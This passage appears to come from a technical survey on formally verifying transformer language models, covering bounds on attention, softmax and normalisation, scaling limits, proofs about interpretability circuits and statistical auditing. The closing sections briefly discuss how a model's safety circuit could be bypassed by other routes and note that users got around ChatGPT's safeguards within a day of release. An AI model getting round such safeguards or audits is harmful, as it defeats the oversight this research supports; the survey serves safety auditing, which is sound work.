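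Linear bounds keep more of this information, but the graph of q·k is a saddle, which no plane fits closely. One sound pair of planes is:

```
-q - k - 1  ≤  q·k  ≤  q - k + 1
```

When q and k are both 0, their product is 0, but these planes allow any value from −1 to 1. An attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8. If every query and key entry ranged from −1 to 1, the planes would allow any score from −8 to 8 even when all the entries are 0 and the true score is therefore 0. Smaller perturbations produce much less error, because ranges a tenth as wide make the error a hundred times smaller.

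The softmax function causes a different loss. With two scores between −1 and 1, the extreme values of each weight are:

```
lowest:    e^-1 / (e^-1 + e^1)  =  0.12
highest:   e^1  / (e^1 + e^-1)  =  0.88
```

These ranges are exact for each weight, but they omit that the two weights add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 10, the attention output is 10 whatever the scores. An analysis that keeps only the two ranges allows both weights to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, so it puts the output between 2.4 and 17.6.

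*Layer normalisation* rescales the numbers that represent a token by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If there are only two numbers, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller −1, however far apart they are, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result jumps when the numbers swap order. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds even away from the jump. If one number lies between 2 and 4 and the other between 0 and 1, the larger number's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both lie between 0.5 and 2. Dividing one interval by the other gives 0.25 to 4, although the true result is always 1.

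The competition's vision transformers avoid this problem by using batch normalisation instead. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each number by a fixed constant and adds another, so linear bounds are exact for it. Verifying an existing language model means handling whatever normalisation it already uses.

Splitting into cases also helps less than it does with ReLUs. One split makes a ReLU linear on each side, but an exponential stays curved however many times its range is split. α,β-CROWN can split the ranges of such functions, but it may need many splits to get a tight bound.

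### Tighter bounds on attention

The planes above come from a 2020 extension of CROWN by Shi and others, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses as its baseline. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which is based on zonotopes. In an ordinary zonotope, each noise term varies independently between -1 and 1, so 3·e1 + 4·e2 can reach 7. DeepT's *multi-norm zonotopes* can also limit several noise terms jointly. If (e1, e2) has to stay within a circle of radius 1, the maximum is only 5.

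Several methods from 2026 make the bounds adjustable, as α-CROWN did for ReLUs. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, took this route in January. BuFFeT, the tool that Liu and colleagues published in May, gets its parameter from a second upper plane, k − q + 1, which is the mirror image of the one above. The product lies below both planes, so it lies below the smaller of the two, which a ReLU can express:

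```
min(q - k + 1, k - q + 1)  =  q - k + 1 - ReLU(2·(q - k))
```

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line of slope α gives the plane 1 + (1 − 2α)·(q − k), which is a sound upper bound for every α from 0 to 1. The original plane has α = 0 and its mirror image has α = 1. A verifier can choose α by a fixed rule or by gradient descent, as it does for ordinary ReLUs. Liu and colleagues tested both options on ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 queries for each. For most queries, their bounds were tighter than those of Shi and others but took longer to compute.

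*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) tightens the bounds on the softmax step. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.06 and 0.79. Interval arithmetic then bounds the weighted average between 0.19 and 2.36, although an average can't exceed the largest value, 2.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi proved that the lowest average always occurs with every score at one end of its range. Some number of the tokens with the smallest values have their highest scores, and the rest have their lowest. The example therefore has only four candidates:

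| Tokens with score 1 (the rest have −1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Value 0 | 0.32 |
| Values 0 and 1 | 0.60 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The exact minimum is 0.32, and by symmetry the maximum is 1.68. For n tokens, the method checks n + 1 candidates instead of 2^n. No method that uses only the score ranges can give a tighter bound, so tightening it requires relations between the scores, or between scores and values.

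The table shows how much this step helped on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. The models cut each image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Each percentage is the share of correctly classified test images for which the verifier proved that the label can't change.

| Task | Largest change per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
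| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In the two-digit task, most of CROWN's failures at 0.03 were due to its loose softmax bounds, since the same networks were provably robust on most images. The low rates for ten digits could come from either fragile networks or bounds that are still too loose.

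Longer inputs are harder to verify. On artificial attention problems, Vertex-Softmax proved the property in 18.0% of trials with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none of 600 trials with 32. Attacks on the 32-token problems left an average margin of about 0.07 in favour of the property, so at least some of those properties probably held. Even a short chatbot prompt can have more than 32 tokens.

### Why the product is the hard part

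*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) found that an attention head's worst case is hard to compute mainly because the query can vary, not because of softmax. If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. A verifier can rarely treat the query as fixed, because attention in the first layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so changing an early word usually changes the queries of every later token from the second layer on.

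Ataei's method replaces each product with a new variable, for instance x·x with Y. It then arranges the variables in a matrix and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that all actual products satisfy. For x·x, this means Y ≥ x², which rules out the negative values that intervals allow. Another constraint gives an exact lower bound on the exponential inside the softmax, and a straight line bounds it from above. The result is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

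The error in Ataei's bound is also guaranteed to shrink quickly as the perturbation gets smaller. Halving a small perturbation roughly halves how far a head's output can move but cuts the error to about a quarter, so the bound is nearly exact for small perturbations. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for linear bounds or zonotopes on transformers. Without one, an auditor who gets a weak bound can't tell whether the model is fragile or the method overestimates how far the output can move.

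Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small by perturbing each head's normalised input tokens. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN loses precision because it bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even when they can't occur together. Single-neuron relaxations of ReLUs lose precision for a similar reason. But we can learn little about the model's answer from a bound on one head, because the answer also depends on every other head and layer.

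### Attempts on a whole language model

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended bounds through all of GPT-2 small, up to its choice of the next token. Its method uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which can contain products of noise terms. If q = e1 and k = e2, the method stores their product, e1·e2, exactly. It also keeps the constraint that softmax weights add up to 1, which would give exactly 10 in the earlier example with two equal values. For layer normalisation, it uses a limit of √(d − 1) on the size of each of the d normalised numbers before the layer's learned scaling. With two numbers, this limit is 1, which narrows the earlier range of 0.25–4 to 0.25–1.

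Multiplying two expressions with 100 terms each can give 10,000 terms, so exact products soon become unmanageable. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate all the preceding layers with one linear formula plus an error term. They estimate the error by sampling and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. If the true error anywhere in the region is larger than this scaled estimate, the certificate can be wrong.

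The end-to-end results are therefore strong tests rather than proofs. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size, which supports the estimates but can't rule out an error. Zhang and colleagues also derive an error bound that needs no sampling. On a small four-layer transformer, this bound was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate, so using it would probably make many certificates fail.

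On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases, and attacks failed to break 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The linear formula covered 8,192 input numbers, which is only eight tokens at 1,024 numbers each.

These regions are also too small to contain any text except the original, since the perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. This is an extreme form of the embedding gap. The certificate covers only numerical changes that no user could make by typing.

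NeuralSAT's developers are also working on transformers. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen published *ZonoGPT*, which works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

### Size, memory and what counts as success

Researchers have made much faster progress on increasing the size of the networks on which an analysis can finish. Scepter, the tool used for the DeepPoly run on 13.6 million neurons, takes advantage of the fact that much of the work depends only on a network's architecture. For example, if two consecutive layers each compute every output from three neighbouring values, each output of the second layer depends on five neighbouring inputs to the first, whatever the weights are. Scepter works out such patterns in advance and generates a program that calculates only the coefficients that can be nonzero.

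Singh and colleagues used Scepter to run DeepPoly on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons. None of the other DeepPoly tools they tested could finish analyzing either network, and the largest network any of them finished had about 968,000 neurons. Scepter was on average 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, on the networks that both tools finished.

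A tool that finishes an analysis has computed sound bounds, but these may be too loose to prove anything useful, such as bounds of minus one million to one million on every output. Faster analysis can still lead to more proofs when a verifier splits the input range, because the verifier then analyses the same network many times. In one such test, with a limit of 25 seconds per query, Scepter proved 68 properties that auto_LiRPA could not.

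The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, almost 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16. Each transformer query lets every colour value change by one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer queries, compared with every query for VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues note that the designers had removed the images that a basic method could easily verify, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that a small transformer can be harder to verify than a much larger convolutional network.

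The number of inputs that vary also affects how hard a network is to verify. The competition's image generators have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain transformer layers, but each takes only five input numbers. That is few enough for a verifier to split their ranges into smaller pieces, whereas even a short prompt takes thousands of input numbers.

Attention also makes the analysis itself larger. A convolution reads a small window, so most coefficients in its bounds are zero. Attention connects each token with every token before it, so after one layer the coefficients fill about half the matrix in a model that reads left to right, and all of it in a model that reads in both directions. GPT-3, from 2020, represents each token with 12,288 numbers and reads up to 2,048 tokens. Storing one dense matrix of coefficients between two of its layers would take:

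```
numbers per layer    12,288 × 2,048              =  25 million
coefficients         25 million × 25 million     =  6.3 × 10^14
memory               4 bytes each                =  2.5 petabytes
```

Storing the full matrix would take the memory of about 32,000 graphics processors with 80 GB each. A verifier could compute it a few rows at a time, but each row takes roughly as much work as running the layers it covers. Bounding all the numbers in just one of GPT-3's 96 layers would therefore take about 25 million such runs.

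Dividing the work among several processors solves only part of this problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that developers use to train large models. One of these, *tensor parallelism*, divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices. Using two processors cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But because this method uses plain intervals for some neurons, its bounds were off by up to 792 on a six-layer network.

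Their other method, *fully sharded data parallelism*, stores part of every weight matrix on each processor and assembles a full matrix only when a layer needs it. The bounds are bitwise identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. However, each processor must still store the full coefficient matrices, which are the main problem in the GPT-3 estimate. A tool for large transformers would have to divide these matrices without falling back on intervals.

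### Loops and generated text

Analyzing a chatbot's whole reply requires covering a loop of unknown length, a problem that fixpoints and widening solve in ordinary programs.

Researchers first needed fixpoints for *equilibrium networks*, which apply the same layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. Here is a minimal example, with x between 0 and 1:

```
repeat:   z = 0.5·z + x
```

The loop settles at z = 2x, so the true range is 0 to 2. An interval analysis that starts at z = 0 gets upper bounds of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach 2 but never reach it. Widening the upper bound to infinity would be sound but useless. A better method is to guess a slightly larger range, such as 0 to 2.1, and apply one step of the loop to it. The result, 0 to 2.05, lies inside the guess, so a loop that starts in the guessed range can never leave it.

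Checking whether one set contains another is easy for intervals but hard for zonotopes. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) introduces a zonotope with an extra box-shaped error term, which makes this check fast while keeping the transfer rules precise. The loops it analyzes process one fixed input until the result settles, unlike text generation, where a chatbot's input grows with every step.

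Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, came closer to solving the problem for models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads text with a memory of fixed size. For each token, such a model multiplies every number in its memory by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds something new. If the factor is 0.5 and the added amount is between 0 and 1, the same range as above covers texts of every length. Xie and Alanwar proved that, for this kind of memory, repeating the step doesn't loosen the bounds any more than computing the factors and added amounts with intervals already does.

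Whether interval bounds work depends on the type of memory update. In one example, each step rotates a pair of numbers and shrinks it to 85% of its length. The true values stay small, but the interval bounds grow by 20% per step because a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. Using discs as bounds avoids this problem because a rotated disc fits inside a disc of the same size.

Xie and Alanwar then trained small two-layer models to judge film reviews and placed copies of another text before each review. In their best results, one type of model was 83.7% accurate. For 72.2% of the reviews, they certified that its answer stays correct for any number of copies, even if someone replaces words with synonyms. Certifying against synonyms is more relevant to real text than certifying against tiny changes to embeddings. But the training also limited how long the model could retain information.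 When 4,096 neutral words followed a review, the model's output contained no detectable trace of the review.

A transformer has no memory of fixed size, because it stores keys and values for every token it has read. Xie and Alanwar point out that verifiers for transformers work only for inputs of a given length. ARC-Tran, a 2024 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, gets around part of this problem by treating a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network. For a fixed query, attention can process tokens one by one and keep only two running totals:

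```
N  =  N + e^score · value
D  =  D + e^score
output  =  N / D
```

A verifier can then merge the totals for different versions of a text, for example with and without an extra word. This lets ARC-Tran cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. It certifies how a model responds to an edited input, but doesn't analyze the text the model then generates.

Finite bounds exist for a transformer on texts of any length. Attention outputs are averages of value vectors, so they can't lie outside the range of those vectors, and layer normalisation limits how large the values can be. In GPT-2 small, no normalised number can exceed about 27.7 before the learned scaling. However, because these bounds cover every possible text, they would be far too wide to prove much about any particular prompt.

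Choosing the next token also makes verification harder. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, a verifier may be able to prove that this token stays the same for every input in the region. It can then add the token to the input and repeat the process for each remaining token of the reply. But if the bounds allow either of two tokens to score highest, the verifier has to follow both. If this happened at each of 100 steps, there would be about 10^30 possible replies.

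Most chatbots choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes verification harder. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, every reply is possible and a property such as "the model never writes X" cannot hold. The verifier would have to bound the probability of a bad reply instead.

Program analysis usually avoids having too many cases by merging them. A verifier could do this by putting one box around the embeddings of all the tokens that might come next. Xie and Alanwar tried this for contexts made up of any tokens from a given set. They certified 75.7% of the reviews for one type of model and 85.5% for another when the set contained one token, but none when it contained eight.

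## Proving claims about parts of a language model

An auditor can try to prove a claim about one part of a language model instead of analysing the whole model. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what algorithms trained networks run, look for *circuits*, which are small parts of a network that they propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The auditor states what a circuit computes, chooses a bounded set of inputs, and tries to prove the statement for every input in the set.

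Suppose a model has read `He said "hello` and has to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A researcher might propose that one attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the output. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the type of the opening mark.

### Causal abstraction and abstract interpretation

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm like this one faithfully describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a common foundation for many interpretability methods. The researcher links each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network, using a map α that translates the network's internal numbers into values of the variable. The algorithm must predict what happens when someone interferes with the network.

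To test the quotation hypothesis, the researcher runs the model on a prompt with a double quotation mark but replaces the head's output with its output from a prompt with a single quotation mark. This corresponds to setting the algorithm's variable to "single", so the model should choose a single closing mark if the hypothesis is correct.

With f for a step of the network and F for the matching step of the simpler system, the two theories require:

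```
abstract interpretation    f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F(A))    for every description A
causal abstraction         α(f(s)) = F(α(s))    for every state s, including

states set by intervention
```

Abstract interpretation allows vague answers, such as "between 0 and 4" for the running example's output, whereas causal abstraction requires the exact value of every variable. Exact values are far more informative when the equation holds, but it rarely holds exactly for large models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on these models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. Researchers usually sample interventions and report how often the algorithm predicted the result. An algorithm that is right 99% of the time may be a good explanation, but it doesn't over-approximate the network's behaviour, so it can't support a proof about every input.

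Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrowed more from program analysis. They point out that causal abstraction has a map from the network to the algorithm but no map like γ in the other direction. With both maps, they can replace any step of the network with the matching step of the algorithm and see whether the output changes. They also compare the internal values directly, both for single steps and for all steps up to a given point. The cumulative comparison matters because errors in single steps can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

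Palumbo and colleagues still check these conditions on samples, so they can estimate how often an explanation fails but can't prove that it never does.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an explanation of how a model works into a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and about 8,000 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 17 million possible inputs.

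Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, so they studied the weights to find a shorter proof. They found that the model's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. On the input 50, 12, 7, 30, nearly all the attention therefore goes to 50.

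Each proof consists of a program that calculates a bound from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this bound can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of operations the program needs.

One proof uses the fact that, in these models, the answers on inputs with many different numbers follow from the answers on simpler inputs. In the input 50, 12, 7, 30, the last number has a special role because the model answers from that position. Suppose the model answers 50 on every input that ends in 30, contains 50, and fills the remaining places with 50, 30 or only one of the other numbers, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 or 50, 7, 7, 30. Then it must also answer 50 on 50, 12, 7, 30. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, which takes about four million times fewer operations.

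Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which can lose precision in the same way as interval analysis. Suppose an output is the sum of 10y and z − 10y, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between 0 and 0.1. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0, but adding the minimums of the two terms gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average part of one term into the other. The average of the second term over z is 0.05 − 10y. Moving it into the first term leaves 0.05 there and z − 0.05 in the second. Their minimums, 0.05 and −0.05, add up to the correct answer, 0.

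| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the free parameters that someone would still have to measure if the explanation were correct. Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding and gave weaker bounds. But among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. The bound can therefore be used to grade explanations, as in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). That paper's new explanation of networks trained on a problem from algebra led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations.

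Details that the explanation left out limited how well the shortest proofs worked. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and the product almost exactly matches the simple form in the explanation, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up. One option they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

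Some of the proofs cover far more inputs than anyone could test. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the three-number proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Checking every input would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. These models have no ordinary layers between attention steps, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how such a layer works in a network that does modular addition.

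### Circuits that a solver can check

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to use a constraint solver to prove claims about circuits in a language model. The two tasks were choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. The claims cover only the choice between the two tokens in each task, so the model may give a higher score to some other token.

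In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 inputs per task, the solver proved four properties of a circuit for each task. Each circuit agrees with a short reference program, does not change its answer when irrelevant parts of the text change, needs each of its connections for at least one input, and keeps its answer when its final internal vector changes slightly.

GPT-2 small was much harder to prove claims about, because products of queries and keys lead to formulas that the solver can't handle at that size. Somani first trained a version with functions that are easier to analyse, using *sparsemax*, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax, and no layer normalisation. These changes raised the loss on web text only from 3.13 to 3.21.

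Even in this model, small circuits were nearly but not perfectly accurate. One bracket circuit was correct on all 256 prompts that Somani used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later circuit scored 255 out of 256. The next was correct on all 512 new prompts, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. A circuit that large explains very little. The best quotation circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt out of 512.

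Somani therefore built a circuit that could be proved. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose where to attend from the tokens and their positions. He then froze the rest of the model and trained only the weights through which these programs read and write. The final circuit uses one of the two programs and has three connections. It runs from the token embeddings through the first ordinary layer and the program to the output. These are the results on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

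| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Chooses the same mark as the reference program | Proved for all 1,280 prompts |
| Ignores irrelevant content | Proved for all 1,280 prompts |
| Needs each of its three connections | 640 prompts fail without any given connection |
| Keeps its answer if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01 | Proved for all 1,280 prompts |

Anyone could check the first property by running the circuit 1,280 times, as Somani acknowledges. The last one does need a proof, because it covers infinitely many vectors. It is easy to prove because the scores are linear in the final vector. If the right mark leads by a margin m, and w is the difference between the two marks' output weights, the answer is safe for any change smaller than:

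```
m / (|w1| + |w2| + ... + |wn|)
```

The smallest safe change on any of the prompts was about 0.015. The proof does not extend to other prompts, and the solver found a very short input, not on the list, for which the circuit fails.

Somani also tested explanations of circuits from another project without changing the circuits. He trained a small ReLU network to imitate each circuit and had the solver compare the network with a proposed program. Both programs had matched every example in their datasets. The solver confirmed the bracket program but refuted the quotation program with the three-token input `! " !`. For that input, the circuit produced a single closing mark, while the program produced a double one.

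### Attention heads in a neighbourhood

Interpretability researchers often identify what an attention head does by looking at individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the head behaves the same way when the token embeddings change slightly. For each head, they try to prove that the most-attended token stays the same, that chosen tokens keep a minimum share of the attention, or that the attention stays about as concentrated as before.

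They describe the possible values with *constrained polynomial zonotopes*, which are polynomial zonotopes with added equations that the noise terms must satisfy. Here are two attention weights that always add up to 1:

```
w1 = 0.5 + 0.3·e1
w2 = 0.5 + 0.3·e2        with the constraint e1 + e2 = 0
```

Requiring weights to add up to 1 can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.45 and 0.7, the second between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third between 0.15 and 0.35. The ranges alone allow the second weight to exceed the first. But if the weights must add up to 1, the second can be at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.4, which is always less than the first.

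To prove which token gets the most attention, the method doesn't need to bound softmax at all, because the token with the highest score always gets the largest weight. It only has to show that each rival's score minus the leader's score stays negative. For example:

```
-1 + 0.3·e1 - 0.5·e1² + 0.4·e1·e2  ≤  -1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.4  =  -0.3
```

Since e1² is never negative, the third term can't raise the total. An analysis that treated e1² as any number between −1 and 1 would get an upper bound of 0.2, and the proof would fail.

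Zhang and colleagues proved, in 70.2% of 480 cases, that changing each embedding coordinate by up to 0.001 could not change which token received the most attention in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Attacks did change it in 27.3% of cases, so no method could have certified more than 72.7%. CROWN certified 43.5%. These proofs involve only about 1.2 million of the model's 124 million parameters because the first layer's attention scores depend on little besides its query and key weights.

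Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that other researchers had found to attend from the second mention of a name back to the first. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, they certified one head on every prompt for changes of up to 0.0005, but the other on only one prompt. This is good evidence that the first head's behaviour is stable. It is weaker evidence that the other head is fragile, because a failed proof only means "unknown" and that head showed the expected pattern on only 36 of the 60 unchanged prompts.

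Other results look wrong. For changes of up to 0.005, Zhang and colleagues certified in 85.4% of cases that a chosen token keeps at least a fifth of the attention, but the property survived attacks in only 44.8%. A sound method can never certify more cases than survive an attack, so if both figures refer to the same property and the same 480 cases, at least 195 certificates are false. Zhang and colleagues present the higher figure as a strength of their method. The results for the most-attended token don't have this problem in GPT-2, and they don't depend on the softmax bounds.

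Certificates for all of GPT-2 small are less secure because they rely on the sampled error estimate described in the previous section. An earlier version multiplied the estimate by 1.5, and attacks broke two certified cases. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which removed both failures but reduced the share of cases certified at 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

On BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, they also tried regions that contain real sentences. Each region held five paraphrases and all mixtures of their embeddings, and was up to 3,500 times wider than the usual one. Depending on the set of paraphrases, they certified which token received the most attention in 43% to 57% of cases for one first-layer head and in 0% to 57% for the other. But the five paraphrases are the only sentences known to lie in such a region, and an auditor could just run the model on those.

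### What the rest of the model does

A proof about a circuit doesn't cover the rest of the model, which is an obvious objection to all this work. For each approach, the table shows the largest case with a substantial guarantee and how much of the model that guarantee covers. The table leaves out any results from Zhang and colleagues that depend on sampling.

| Work | Largest model | Guarantee | Covers |
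|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | About 10,000 parameters | At least 88.4% average accuracy at finding the largest of 20 numbers | The whole model |
| Somani | A modified GPT-2 small | Four properties of closing quotation marks on 1,280 prompts | A three-connection circuit with everything else switched off |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | The most-attended token in 70.2% of 480 cases | The first layer's attention scores |

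Somani's measurements show that the objection is serious. Before changing any heads, he switched off the two he planned to replace, and the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, evidently because other parts of the network could do the same job. Switching both off after he had installed the programs and trained their weights gave the same result. The proof that the circuit needs the one remaining program is correct, since removing it from the circuit makes the circuit fail on half of the prompts, but the full model hardly needs that program.

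This matters for safety because an auditor might prove that a circuit refuses dangerous requests while another route through the model answers them. Switching off a circuit that produces dangerous answers could also fail, because another route might still produce them.

The usual proposal for extending a proof about a circuit to the whole model is to bound the effect of everything outside the circuit. Somani's robustness result implies that if the rest of the model never changed any number in the final vector by more than 0.015, the full model would choose the same mark as the circuit on all 1,280 prompts. The proof would then cover the whole model. Somani doesn't bound this effect, which is probably far larger than 0.015 because it includes the output of 143 other attention heads.

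Gross and colleagues account for the whole model by assuming the worst about everything they can't explain. As a result, they can prove only that accuracy is at least 70% for models that are almost always right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Its guarantees can also cover a continuous range of values patched into the network, but its experiments use only image models.

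*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measured how far common interpretability tools differ from the language models they describe. Researchers often study a large model through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a layer's internal vector as a short list of active *features*, each with a readable label. A *transcoder* does the same for the calculation in an ordinary layer. Both are approximate, so the explanation leaves out part of what the model computes.

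The features can change a lot even when the meaning of the text stays the same. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features about pathogens, but after a small change of wording the main features concerned workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after such changes in five small language models. Averaged over a model's layers, the overlap (where 1 means identical lists) was between 0.37 and 0.79 after they replaced one word with a synonym, and between 0.13 and 0.54 after another model rephrased the sentence. Some of this change is legitimate, because the models can process the new wording differently. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word replacements.

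Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the missing part, which is the difference between the layer's actual vector and the autoencoder's output, over a region around each sentence. In an early layer of GPT-2, they typically proved that no number in the vector was off by more than 1, but rewording the sentence can change the model's own vector by about as much. The bounds were larger in later layers. This was only partly because the bounds were loose, since attacks found large differences there too. Training the autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced the proven difference in GPT-2's layer 6 by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature stays in the top 20. They also obtained bounds for individual layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

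Each of these bounds covers one layer and a region that Ladner and Althoff built from sampled inputs. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region they assumed for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the region is still about five times too small. A proof for the whole model would bound the error at every layer, but an autoencoder can reproduce a layer accurately and still lack a feature for the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

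## What an auditor can claim about a frontier model

No verifier can yet prove that a frontier model gives no dangerous help, because the models are too large to bound usefully and the property has no accepted formal definition. An auditor can still report a violation with confidence. Claims that violations are rare or impossible are harder to support, and the auditor has to narrow them to some set of inputs, outputs or components.

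### Random samples

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts independently at random from a chatbot's recent traffic and finds no violation in the replies. If a share p of all such prompts leads to a violation, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^3000, and:

```
(1 - p)^3000  =  0.05     when p = 0.000998
```

If an auditor tests a model on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from one source and finds no violations, the auditor can claim, at 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of prompts from this source lead to a violation. With any higher violation rate, a test of this size would find no violations less than 5% of the time. In general, the limit after n samples without a violation is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million samples. A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%.

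The calculation needs no access to the weights and works for a model of any size. But at a violation rate of 0.1%, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could produce 10,000 violations a day without contradicting the claim.

Such results are also easy to overstate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test only shows that the rate is below about three failures per million miles.

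The auditor also needs someone to judge the replies. If the judges miss a fifth of all violations, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If developers correct the model's errors on the 3,000 prompts, the auditor has to draw new prompts.

The limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it is nearly useless against an adversary. In the running example, about one input in 40,000 violates the property o ≤ 1.9999, so 3,000 random inputs would contain no violation about 93% of the time. The auditor would then be correct to claim a violation rate of at most 0.1%, but a gradient attack would soon find an input that makes o equal 2. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT tested in detail for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

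A change in ordinary use can have a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule on 5% of prompts in one language and never in others, and that language makes up 1% of traffic. The overall rate is then 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 prompts has a 22% chance of finding no violations. If the company then launches in a new country and that language grows to half of all traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, which is 25 times the auditor's limit of 0.1%.

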